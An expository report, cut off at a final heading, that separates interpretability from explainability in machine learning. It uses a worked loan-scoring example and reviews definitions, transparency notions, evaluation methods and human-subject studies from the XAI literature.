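# Interpretability and explainability in machine learning, and what telling them apart changes for measurement

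## The two words and the example used throughout

Roughly, a machine-learning model is interpretable to the degree that a person can understand how it works, and explainable to the degree that it outputs reasons for its decisions. The study of both properties is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. It matters in practice because models now help decide who gets a loan, a flat or a course of treatment, and the law sometimes entitles people to an answer when they ask why. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites a rule under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act that requires a creditor who turns down an application to disclose the principal reasons and accurately describe the factors the creditor considered or scored.

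A model here is a fixed rule that turns an input into an output. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, write it as a function f_θ(x), where x is the input, θ is the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the rule), and the value of f_θ(x) is the prediction. Training is the procedure that sets the parameters from past data. For example, a bank with records of old loans can have a computer search for the parameters that best separate the loans customers repaid from those they did not. Each measured property that goes into the model, such as a person's income, is a feature. "Prediction" is the standard word for any output, even when nobody is forecasting anything, so a decision to refuse a loan counts as one.

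### The loan model

A lender scores every applicant on three features:

score = 2 × income − 3 × existing debts + 1 × years in the job

Income is measured in tens of thousands, debts are counted, and the lender approves a score of 6 or more. One applicant has an income of 4 (40,000), two existing debts and three years in the job. The score is 2 × 4 − 3 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 8 − 6 + 3 = 5, so the lender refuses the loan.

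This is a linear model, the simplest kind in common use. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, give the general form as y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ. The sign of each coefficient k shows whether a feature raises or lowers the result, and its size shows how strongly. In the loan model a₀ is zero and the coefficients are 2, −3 and 1. The sizes depend on the units, so with income in thousands the first coefficient would be 0.2 and every decision would stay the same. Mumuni and Mumuni also warn that coefficients become harder to read when features move together, as income and years in a job tend to. The coefficient of 1 on "years in the job" describes exactly what the formula does with a year, but it may be a poor guide to how a year in the job relates to repaying a loan.

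A second lender uses a model made of 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features (more than one debt? income below 4.5?). Each tree votes to approve or refuse the applicant, and the majority decides. Suppose this model makes the same decision as the formula for every possible applicant, so the second lender also refuses our applicant. Such a match is possible if both lenders round income to the nearest thousand and count debts and years in whole numbers. There are then only finitely many different applicants within any realistic range, and enough trees with enough branches can match the formula on all of them.

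The two models always make the same decisions, so they have the same error rates and approval rates for every group of people. Nobody can tell them apart from their decisions alone. Any difference between them is in how they work and in what people can learn about that.

Many people would call the 500-tree model a black box. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a widely read survey, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) treat a black box as the opposite of a transparent model. They name ensembles (models that pool many smaller ones, as this one does) and deep neural networks as the techniques that introduced the problem. The term covers two different situations. The glossary in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) defines a black box as a system whose inputs and outputs can be observed, but whose mapping between them is unknown or excessively complex. The mapping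 is often unknown because users lack access, which is why Gambhir and colleagues count commercial language models as black boxes. The 500-tree lending model is excessively complex instead, since anyone can print out its trees but there are 500 of them to read. The printout might still be useful to the engineer who built the model, and the same glossary distinguishes glass boxes for developers, for experts in the subject and for ordinary users.

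The second lender can offer the applicant a post hoc explanation, which is produced after the fact, usually by a separate method, for a model that its makers did not design for people to follow. Without opening a single tree, an analyst could feed the 500-tree model a copy of the applicant with one debt instead of two, see the refusal turn into an approval, and report that the number of debts was the reason. According to Mumuni and Mumuni, most XAI techniques are of this kind, and the known risk is that the explanation does not follow the model's true rationale. An explanation that is true of the model is usually called faithful. Here, one debt fewer would have brought approval, but it is more doubtful that debts were *the* reason, because a fourth year in the job would have brought approval as well.

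### What other writers mean by the two words

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, reviews the literature and finds no consensus on how to use the two terms. Some writers hold that interpretability comes first, since the outputs of a model with transparent workings can be explained by default. Others hold that an explainable model is interpretable by default, but that an interpretable one may fail to yield a valid explanation. Many use the words interchangeably, especially in surveys and applied work. Zhong chose the literature for its variety, so the review cannot show how common each position is.

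Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language software and asked whether they distinguish the two words. Seven said the words are interchangeable. Ten took explainability to be about a model's outputs and decisions, regardless of its inner workings, and ten took interpretability to be about those inner workings. With only 15 interviewees, at least two of the seven must also have taken explainability to be about outputs and decisions. The academics varied more in their usage than the practitioners did. The team approached 94 experts, of whom 14 expressed interest, and found the fifteenth interviewee through a referral, so the findings can't be generalised far.

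Those who do define the two words define them in very different ways. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, uses both for the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call interpretability a passive characteristic, the level at which a model makes sense to an observer, and explainability an active one, which covers anything a model does to clarify its internal functions. Broniatowski, who takes both definitions from experimental psychology, says that interpreting an output means grasping what it means in context, given one's goals and background knowledge, and that explaining it means describing the mechanism that produced it. For Gambhir and colleagues, who write for physicists, interpretability concerns a model's structure, and explainability concerns its scientific content, meaning whether one can connect what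 the model has learned to existing knowledge of the field. *Machine Learning for Multi-messenger Probes of New Physics and Cosmology* (2026) also makes domain knowledge a condition of explainability.

These differences affect how the same arithmetic is classified. The example's sum, 8 − 6 + 3 = 5, falls below the threshold of 6. In a NIST report, Broniatowski works through a very similar case, in which an algorithm rejects a would-be tenant. There, the *explanation* is that putting the tenant's values into the model's equation gives a result below the cut-off. The *interpretation* is that the tenant has no rental history and should start acquiring one. Under the definitions in Gambhir and colleagues' physics review, the same sum would belong to interpretability, because it shows how the output depends on the inputs and the parameters. Explaining would begin only when somebody connected the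 −3 with what lenders know about debt and default.

Individual works are inconsistent too. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues criticize the "interchangeable misuse" of the words, but a few paragraphs later they define interpretability as the ability to explain something in understandable terms. Mumuni and Mumuni distinguish the two words with some care, then say they will use them interchangeably, as others do.

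### Whether the vocabulary matters

Stephen Casper, who works on interpretability himself, writes in *EIS II*, part of his series on interpretability for engineers, that he has stopped caring about any particular definition of the term and that it has no fundamental importance to an engineer. He judges a technique by whether it helps someone to describe, debug or repair a model, and by that standard a test-set score or a look at the training data is as good as an analysis of neurons. He makes the case with a parable about a real failure in 2015, when Google's image software labelled Black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice, an expert, puts enormous effort into studying the network's internals, identifies the parts that seem responsible and publishes a detailed hypothesis. When another researcher edits the model as the hypothesis suggests, it starts to label many gorillas as humans.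 Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data, notices how few Black people are in it and proposes more representative data. Retraining mostly fixes the problem.

Casper invented the two researchers and their results, so the story illustrates his view but isn't evidence for it. (A reader points out under the post that Google's actual remedy, at least as of 2018, was to stop the software from labelling anything a gorilla.) His point about ends is still sound, and it also applies to lending. Someone worried that a lender turns away too many people from one part of town can find out by counting decisions, without needing the word "interpretability". The count will be the same for the formula and the 500 trees.

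The difficulty arises when one person writes the word into a regulation or contract and another has to test for it. Suppose a rule requires lending models to be interpretable, and two examiners test for this. One gives loan officers the full workings of each model and checks whether they can foresee its decisions. The formula passes easily, and the 500 trees presumably fail. The other checks whether each lender can send a reason to the people it refuses. Both lenders pass, though the one with the 500 trees needs a post hoc tool. The examiners disagree about the 500-tree model, although neither has made a mistake, because they tested for different properties.

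Others have made this reply in general terms. Zhong holds that unclear concepts limit the evaluation and comparison of explanation methods, and Broniatowski expects better definitions to make it possible to develop metrics. Both are expectations, but the people whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed did name ambiguous terminology and the lack of agreed evaluation metrics among the obstacles they face, though this does not prove that one causes the other. Casper could probably accept most of this reply. He objects to treating one family of methods as special, but has no objection to definitions as long as people are clear. His examples of useful findings include the statement that a model handles 85% of the data correctly, which makes clear what was measured.

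### The usage adopted here

From here on, *interpretability* means how well a given person can understand how a model produces its outputs. It depends on the person as well as the model, so the same model can be more interpretable to its engineer than to an applicant. One way to gauge it is to test how well the person can predict the outputs, which researchers call simulatability. *Explainability* means a model's ability, alone or with an added tool, to output reasons for its decisions. Later sections examine a proposal that explainability consists of the type and completeness of those reasons. An *explanation* is whatever somebody offers, or a system outputs, as the reason for one or more of a model's outputs. It can be a statement, a list, a picture or a rule, and it does not have to be true to count as an explanation.

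Other definitions would also have been reasonable. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* likewise uses provisional working definitions without claiming to settle the wider dispute. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), a paper on rating the credibility of websites, makes nearly the same distinction as this report, between understanding a model's internal mechanics and providing a reason for a specific output. It limits explainability to reasons given after the fact, a restriction the definition above omits because a model may also produce its reasons as part of its normal operation. Zhong's definitions and most of the interviewees' descriptions are also close to the ones used here.

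The main argument for separating the words this way is that each then refers to something one can examine, which is a person with a model in front of them for interpretability and the reasons produced for explainability. One can also ask for both. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, objects to treating them as substitutes, a habit that has led researchers to develop explanation techniques for black boxes and to ignore those techniques when working on interpretable models. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), a technical specification on the field's objectives and methods, also has both words in its title.

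The choice has two drawbacks. Readers used to Broniatowski's report will have to adjust, because here the applicant's sum is a matter of interpretability when the question is whether a person can follow it, and an explanation only when somebody offers it as the reason for the refusal. There is also no separate term for the physicists' question of whether a model's workings fit with what a field already knows.

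## How well a person can understand a model

Whether someone understands a model depends partly on what they want to do with it. A loan officer may want to predict the decision on one applicant, while an examiner may want to know whether the model ever penalises something it should ignore. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) treat interpretability as a hidden property that nobody can set or measure directly. Researchers can instead change things that may influence it, such as the number of features or whether people can see the coefficients, and measure things it may affect, such as how well people predict the model's outputs.

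Interpretability is a relation between a model, a person and a task. The claim "this model is interpretable" leaves out the person and the task. A more complete claim is that a loan officer with a pencil can work out the model's decision on any applicant within a minute. A researcher can test this by timing a few loan officers.

### Three senses of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) uses "transparency" to mean understanding a model's mechanism, and distinguishes three senses of the term.

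*Simulatability* concerns the whole model. Lipton suggests that a person should be able to take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind the prediction. The loan formula takes two multiplications, a subtraction, an addition and a comparison with 6. If each tree in the 500-tree twin asks at most ten questions about an applicant, a clerk has up to 5,000 questions to answer. At two seconds each, that takes almost three hours, plus the time to count the votes. A careful clerk would reach the right decision, but three hours is too long at a loan desk, though it might be acceptable in a court case. Lipton admits that "reasonable time" is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition keep the ambiguity within several orders of magnitude.

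*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In the formula, every further debt takes three points off the score, whatever the applicant's income. The 500 trees also have some intuitive parts, because they use the same three inputs and every question reads as plain text ("more than one debt?"). But nobody can say what a single question contributes without looking at the rest of its branch and at the other 499 votes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which adopts Lipton's three senses, requires that people can analyse the components independently, and the trees fail that requirement.

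Lipton also warns against trusting coefficients too readily. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes old age or infancy. The coefficient of −3 in the loan formula might likewise change if the lender added a fourth feature and retrained the model.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Lipton notes that one can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, whereas nobody can guarantee in advance that deep learning methods will work on a new problem. If the first lender fitted its formula to old loans by a standard method, a second run on the same records would give the same coefficients. Common methods for growing many trees make random choices, so a second run would usually give a different set of 500. Neither fact helps the applicant much, since the lender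 has finished training by the time anyone applies. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses the same term differently, for models whose mathematical process from input to output can be examined. The 500 trees would meet that definition, because anyone can print them out and inspect them.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat the three senses as nested, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's definitions do not require this. Suppose the lender removes the labels from the loan formula and publishes only 2A − 3B + C, with approval at 6 or more. Anyone given the values of A, B and C can still compute every decision, but nobody can say what the −3 stands for. The formula is still simulatable but no longer decomposable, because Lipton excludes models with anonymous features from that category.

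### With only the model to go by

Leblanc defines a model's degree of interpretability by how well a given person, called the judge, can understand its decision process from the model alone. To understand the process, the judge has to know the role of each parameter and feature and how they interact to produce a prediction. The definition also mentions a task, by which Leblanc means the prediction problem, such as predicting who will repay a loan, rather than what the judge wants to do.

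The words "nothing else" separate interpretability from explainability, because a post hoc tool doesn't make the 500 trees themselves any easier to follow.

There are also limits to what a person can learn from an interpretable model. Leblanc illustrates this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that look very different when plotted but give approximately the same regression line. Similarly, a judge who understands the loan formula perfectly cannot tell from it what the old loans looked like. The judge also cannot certify from it that the formula is fair. For example, years in the job may carry information about an applicant's age, but the formula shows only how it uses the years.

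Leblanc concludes that interpretability is subjective, an opinion on which two judges may differ completely. That seems too strong, because whether a particular judge can work out the model's decisions is a testable fact about that judge. Two judges may still disagree about whether the 500 trees are clear, and one may simply prefer trees to formulas. Leblanc also accepts that many metrics could measure the degree of interpretability, so the disagreement may be mostly about preferences, which a test of that ability would not capture.

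### Three hard cases

A complete decision tree with nine levels of yes-or-no questions has 1,023 nodes, made up of 511 questions and 512 leaves, the end points that hold the decisions. Every applicant reaches a decision after nine questions. Each leaf corresponds to one if-then rule. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (2024) points out that a complete tree of height h contains 2^h rules, so this one contains 2⁹ = 512.

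With a decision tree of 512 rules, a loan officer can easily follow the decision on one applicant, but an examiner who must say what kinds of people would be refused has to sort through all the rules. Lipton suggested that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation needed for one prediction. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) measures the two separately, using the depth and the numbers of nodes and leaves for the whole tree, and the number of conditions someone has to check for a single case. That number cannot exceed the depth, but in a lopsided tree with 1,000 nodes the depth can approach 500, so even the loan officer may struggle to follow one decision.

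A linear model with 5,000 features uses all 5,000 coefficients in each decision. At ten seconds per multiplication, working out one applicant's score by hand takes nearly 14 hours, although it is quicker if most of the values are zero, as when the features are counts of words in a letter. Predicting a decision by hand is therefore usually impractical, but anyone can look up a single coefficient and say exactly how one more debt changes the score if nothing else changes. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that very large ones could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

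The third case is a neural network that specialists have partly reverse-engineered. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple calculations, and training sets their parameters. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these calculations do together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field as producing explanations of neural networks that are "Model-level, Ontic, Causal-Mechanistic, and Falsifiable". Roughly, such an explanation is about the network itself, refers to things that really exist in it, traces how one step causes the next, and could be proved wrong by a test.

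Researchers can read every parameter, repeat any experiment exactly and alter any value inside the network. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that researchers understand each individual part and still do not understand the system. The quantities that matter in the computation are generally not single parameters or neurons (the network's basic units), so researchers have to propose candidates and test them.

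Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation's intermediate steps, not just its outputs, to match the network's. They call this property explanatory faithfulness. In the loan examples, the formula always gives the same decision as the 500 trees, but it would be a poor account of how the trees work because nothing in them multiplies income by 2. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge that the whole project depends on the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise to new data.

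Suppose specialists have worked out how a lending network uses an applicant's debts, but little else about it. The network has become more interpretable to them on questions about debts. They may still be unable to predict most of its decisions, and an applicant who has never heard of their work does not understand the network any better. It is less clear how this fits Leblanc's definition, since the specialists learned it by experiment rather than by reading a list of parameters, but it seems reasonable to count experiments on the network as considering the network itself. A colleague who only reads the specialists' report is relying on an explanation. Ayonrinde (2025), in *Position*, argues that current mechanistic methods emphasize faithfulness to the model and could take more account of the person who has to understand the result.

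### Counting parts and testing people

The easiest way to measure interpretability is to count something in the model and assume that a lower count makes the model more interpretable. Leblanc calls a model "sparse" if it has few non-zero parameters and "parsimonious" if it keeps only a few features, and says both properties make transparency easier to achieve. For decision trees, the usual counts are depth and number of leaves.

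Such counts are proxies, and they can miss what makes a model hard to read. *Literati* (2026) describes a method for building decision trees that can use more complex tests at each branching point. On the Rice dataset, one of these trees with 20 leaves matched the training accuracy of an ordinary tree with 40. The leaf count can't show whether a person would find 20 leaves with complex tests easier to understand than 40 with simple ones.

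Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (typical examples). They add that the right model size may depend on the user. Experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know, and someone at a hospital bedside has much less time than a scientist who can spend days on a model's output.

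Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels:

- **Application-grounded** evaluation uses real people and real tasks. For the loan model, lawyers might look for discrimination in actual loan files with the model in front of them.
- **Human-grounded** evaluation uses real people and simplified tasks. Members of the public might study the formula and then predict what it decides for invented applicants.
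- **Functionally-grounded** evaluation uses no people, only a proxy such as the number of coefficients or leaves.

Each evaluation on this list takes fewer resources than the one above it but gives less direct evidence. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate after experiments with people have validated them, and they ask researchers to match the evaluation to the claim. For example, counting leaves can support the claim that one method builds smaller trees than another, but it can't show that loan officers understand those trees.

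In forward simulation, a common human-grounded test, people see an input and predict the model's output. This fits a definition of interpretability quoted in the book chapter *Interpretability*: the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result. Researchers also use simulatability to score explanations, sometimes with language models instead of people, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes. Forward simulation has no set protocol. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and tested decomposability separately by asking how the formula behaves when one variable changes within an interval.

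People can score well on a prediction test without understanding the model. If a lender refuses 80% of applicants, someone who always guesses "refused" will be right 80% of the time. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a study with human participants, avoids this by using equal numbers of cases from two classes, so that guessing gives 50%, and by choosing a task in which background knowledge doesn't help. It treats prediction above chance as a minimal requirement that doesn't guarantee people will make better decisions with the model. The study also examines whether participants who can predict the decisions can put the rule into words.

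In another recent test, *ReShap* (2026) gave 50 people a decision tree and situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man and asked which action the tree would choose. It recorded their accuracy, response times and trust in the tree. Everyone worked with the same tree, so the test cannot show whether a different model would have been easier to follow. The trust ratings also do not measure understanding, since people can trust a model they do not understand.

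### What a simple, visible model did for people

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total, and registered their hypotheses before each one. Participants estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. In the first experiment, the model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or saw it as a black box. Another group had no model. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and the same rounded predictions, so any difference in behaviour between these groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

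For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and finally gave their own estimate of the price. The two-feature model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. People who could see this model predicted its outputs significantly better than the other groups did (p < 0.001, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the presentation had no effect). But in a later analysis that the researchers had not preregistered, the group that saw all eight coefficients of a larger model was worse at predicting its outputs than every other group, including those with a black box.

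On ordinary apartments, participants who saw the simple model followed its predictions no more closely than other participants followed those of the eight-feature black box (p = 0.5). The participants with the simple model would have done better, on average, if they had copied its predictions.

The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet to test whether people notice a model's mistakes. The two-feature model values it at 3 × 350,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000. The researchers considered this far too high because the model doesn't account for the unusual combination of three bathrooms and one bedroom. The table gives the results for this apartment across the four experiments.

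| Experiment | People | Set-up | Effect of seeing the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People stayed closer to the inflated price (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | People stayed closer to the inflated price (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before they saw the model | No significant difference (p = 0.847) |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | Without the warning, people stayed closer to the inflated price (p < 0.001); with it, no significant difference (p = 0.996) |

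So a visible model made people worse at correcting this mistake, unless something else drew their attention to the apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, with people too busy with the coefficients to notice the unusual number of bathrooms. The fourth experiment fits that explanation but does not prove it. The invented apartment has no true selling price. In the first two experiments, seeing the model had no significant effect on people's willingness to depart from it when they priced a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The researchers acknowledge that the participants were laypeople pricing apartments in one neighbourhood with one kind of model.

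The visible coefficients helped the researchers see that the model put too much value on bathrooms, and they used this to design the apartment that the model would misprice. Yet seeing the same coefficients made participants less likely to correct the mistake. This difference is hard to describe if interpretability is a property of the model alone.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people use a model more when they can see how it works. The researchers asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals with the help of an additive model, which resembles the loan formula except that each feature contributes through a curve instead of a fixed coefficient. They varied whether participants could see the curves and whether they could adjust the model's predictions. Being able to adjust the predictions made people significantly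 more willing to use the model. Seeing the curves slightly reduced their errors and produced a small increase in willingness that was not statistically significant. The researchers measured people's choices and the accuracy of their forecasts, so the results don't show whether those who saw the curves understood the model any better.

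## Explainability as the reasons a model gives

Given our applicant's details, the loan formula outputs only a score of 5 and a refusal. A loan officer can see the reason for the refusal within half a minute. The applicant learns only the result, and if they ask for a reason, somebody at the lender has to work it out and write it down.

Explainability is the capacity to output that reason. A model can have this capacity without being asked for a reason, and an examiner can test for it by asking. Zhong defines it as the capacity to construct and communicate an account intended to make an outcome understandable, and treats whether the recipient understands it as a separate, empirical question. Other definitions differ in how much they require. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023), which compares XAI with European law, requires an automatically generated output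 with "the syntactic form of an explanation", though it also requires a full XAI system to be relevant and accurate. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) requires reasons that the recipient can assign meaning to.

The definition used here is closer to the one about form, since an explanation does not have to be true or helpful to count as one. Even a program that printed "Refused because your score was too low" under every refusal would meet this definition.

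### Explaining a decision and defending it

The lender could write to our applicant to explain how it made the decision, saying that the applicant scored 5 and that it approves scores of 6 or more. It could instead write to argue that the decision was a good one, because people with this income and two debts often fail to repay.

A justification is an argument that a decision is good. Miller takes the term from Biran and Cotton's survey *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (2017), and notes that a justification does not necessarily aim to describe the actual decision-making process. Gyevnar and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that stops for a pedestrian. The justification might be that stopping was lawful and safe, which leaves out how the software turned the camera image into a decision to brake.

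If the lender secretly refused people by drawing lots, the statement about repayment would still be true and would still be an argument for refusing this applicant, but the statement about the score would be false. So no one can learn from a justification what the model did. The US rule on credit refusals requires creditors to state the factors they considered or scored, so a justification alone would presumably not satisfy it.

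Justifications are still useful. In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, Biran and McKeown (2017) generated them in ordinary language for people without machine-learning expertise. In a task-based experiment, the justifications significantly helped people judge correctly whether a prediction was accurate. Someone deciding whether to rely on a prediction may care more about that help than about the model's arithmetic.

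Confusing explainability with interpretability causes problems. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* defines explainability as the ability to provide a "reason or justification" for an output. If a loan applicant asks why the model refused them and the lender answers with the model's statement about repayment, the lender is offering that statement as an explanation, but it may well be unfaithful to how the model reached its decision.

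### Two models that separate the notions

The two loan models show that neither interpretability nor explainability includes the other. One model is interpretable without being explainable, and the other is explainable without being interpretable. We need both cases because the first alone would leave open the possibility that explainability is interpretability with something added, as a square is a rectangle with equal sides.

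The formula is understandable, since a loan officer can work through it by hand, but it outputs only a number and a decision, not reasons. Gyevnar and colleagues similarly call linear regression interpretable, because a reasonably skilled user can see how the data lead to the result, but not explainable on its own. It becomes explainable when someone adds a tool that communicates the relevant weights.

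A lender can give reasons for the 500 trees' decisions without anyone understanding the trees. Suppose the lender attaches a tool that changes one feature at a time, reruns the model and prints any change that turns the refusal into an approval. The applicant reads, "With one debt instead of two, we would have approved your loan." This reason is true, but the loan officer still cannot work through the 5,000 questions for the next applicant.

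The remaining combinations are easy to find too:

| | Outputs only the decision | Also outputs a reason |
|---|---|---|
| A loan officer can follow the model | The formula alone | The formula with a program that prints its three terms |
| A loan officer can't follow the model | The 500 trees alone | The 500 trees with the attached tool |

The two cases are also relevant to the disagreement that Zhong found in the literature. The 500 trees with their tool are a counterexample to the claim that explainable models are interpretable by default. The bare formula is a counterexample to the claim that transparent models can explain their outputs by default, but only if "can explain" means that the model outputs an explanation. If it means that an explanation would be easy to add, the claim is plausible, because anyone who understands the formula can write a program that prints 8, −6 and 3.

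*What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) also separates interpretable systems, whose mechanisms users can analyse mathematically, from comprehensible systems, which emit symbols that users can build their own explanation from. It reserves "truly explainable" for systems that use automated reasoning to produce a finished explanation. A tool that printed only the words "debts, income" might make the 500 trees comprehensible in that sense. Under the definition used here, those two words would already be an explanation, although a poor one.

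The argument shows only that one property can be present without the other. In practice the two may often occur together, since a lender who chooses a simple model will probably find it easier to give good reasons.

### Is a readable formula already an explanation?

Someone might object that the formula is itself a reason, because anyone who has read it and knows the applicant's details can see why the lender refused. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) takes the related view that a model's interpretability must be judged by how interpretable the explanations derived from it are. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, cite several philosophers who hold that understanding something always involves having an explanation of it.

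Most of this seems right, and it is consistent with the claim that the formula does not output reasons, even if a person can easily find them. A loan officer who understands the formula can explain the refusal to the applicant, but the officer is then the one producing the explanation. If the officer is on holiday, the applicant still receives only a refusal.

Finding the reasons also takes some work, because the formula does not determine which one to give. Our applicant is one point short, and one debt fewer, one more year in the job, or an extra 5,000 of income would each be enough. The officer could mention any or all of these, or could report the three terms of the sum instead.

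Leblanc lists several things that a readable model does not display by itself, including how an input would have to change to alter the prediction, how important each feature is compared with the others, and how much influence a particular training example had. With the loan formula, the officer can calculate the necessary change in seconds, but with a decision tree of 512 rules, the officer would have to search through many branches for the nearest approval. Inspecting either model will not show which of the old loans mattered most in training.

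### Do explanations matter only because they help people understand?

A different objection is that people want explanations in order to understand something. An explanation that doesn't help its reader understand has failed, and some philosophers would say it was never an explanation. Explainability would then be only a way of providing understanding.

This is a good account of why explanations are valuable, but it does not make the two properties identical. A medicine is valuable because it makes people better, and a drug trial still has to record separately who took the medicine and who recovered. Researchers treat explanations in much the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a measure called explanation utility:

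utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

Here P is the probability that a person correctly predicts what the model does on new cases. Suppose loan officers predict 70% of the trees' decisions correctly with no explanations, and still 70% after reading fifty of the tool's letters. The utility is 0.70 − 0.70 = 0, which is a useful finding about the letters. The researchers could not report it if a text had to improve people's understanding to count as an explanation.

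Erasmus and colleagues answer the philosophers in a similar way. They argue that understanding requires an explanation plus something that depends on the person, so Sally may understand an explanation that John does not. If understanding were part of the definition of explanation, the same text would be an explanation for Sally but not for John. They also hold that people can explain things they do not understand, and that doing so is part of how they learn.

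People also use explanations to persuade and to assign blame, according to psychological work that Miller cites. An applicant might also use the lender's letter to contest the decision, for instance by proving that one of the two debts belongs to somebody else. This would not require any knowledge of how the 500 trees vote.

The objection identifies a real danger. Gyevnar and colleagues cite the legal scholars Edwards and Veale, who warn that the law could end up permitting low-quality automated decisions as long as people receive some explanation, even one they cannot use to challenge the outcome. A rule that only requires reasons could have this effect, so it is worth testing separately whether the reasons help anyone.

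### Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher's rival account

Erasmus and colleagues also separate explainability from interpretability, but define both words differently. On their account, neural networks are already explainable, however complicated they are.

They start from the philosophy of science, where an explanation has three parts: the thing to be explained, whatever does the explaining, and a process that connects them. They consider four well-known theories that differ in the connecting process. In a deductive-nomological explanation, the thing to be explained follows by valid deduction from facts and at least one law. An inductive-statistical explanation uses a statistical law that makes the outcome probable. A third kind of explanation traces causes and their interactions, and a fourth describes the parts of a mechanism and what they do.

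Erasmus and colleagues then argue that complexity does not undermine any of these kinds of explanation. In a deductive explanation, an outcome x follows from a law L and some facts E. If we replace L with a longer list of laws L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ that together imply L, x still follows. The explanation is harder to read, but it is still a deduction. Their indefeasibility thesis is that making an explanation more complex does not make the phenomenon any less explainable.

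Their main example is an 18-layer network that classifies breast tissue in mammograms and agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time in a clinic. To explain one classification, they would list the network's structure, every weight, the numbers in the image and the rule that the most probable class wins. The classification follows from these premises. The same method explains the 500 trees' refusal, which follows from every question in the trees, the applicant's details and the rule that the majority decides. This deduction is thousands of lines long, but on this account it is still a genuine explanation.

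Erasmus and colleagues reserve *interpretation* for what people do when they turn an explanation into another that is easier to understand. One method is to approximate a complicated function with a simpler one. Another is to explain less, which they call local interpretation. For example, if a network computes the absolute value |x|, someone who only needs to explain its behaviour on positive numbers can say that it computes x.

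The same approach works for the loan models. For people with an income of 4 and three years in the job, the score is 8 + 3 − 3 × debts, or 11 − 3 × debts. The score is 8 with one debt and 5 with two, so among these people, both lenders approve exactly those with at most one debt. A reader can understand this rule at once, and it holds for the 500 trees without exception.

*Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of surveys in the field, also applies interpretability to what people receive, defining it as the degree to which the insights provided make sense given the audience's knowledge. On either account, the letter from the tree lender's tool could be interpretable. This report uses interpretability for the model and calls the letter an explanation.

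The indefeasibility thesis seems correct, and it implies that greater accuracy need not make a model less explainable, though people often say it does. Erasmus and colleagues argue that any trade-off is between accuracy and understanding. The definitions used here lead to a similar conclusion, because the 500 trees, once they have a tool, can output reasons as readily as the formula.

Erasmus and colleagues' sense of "explainable" applies to practically every model, so it can't help anyone choose between two lenders. They reject a stronger view, on which explanations are physical things in the world, partly because it would make networks explainable in a way that isn't relevant to machine learning. A lender could make a similar complaint about their own view, since a regulator who asks for an explainable model doesn't want a list of its weights. Erasmus and colleagues would probably reply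 that the regulator should have asked for an *understandable* explanation. That is fair, but the regulator would still have no word for whether the system outputs any reasons at all.

### Must an explanation of a black box be wrong?

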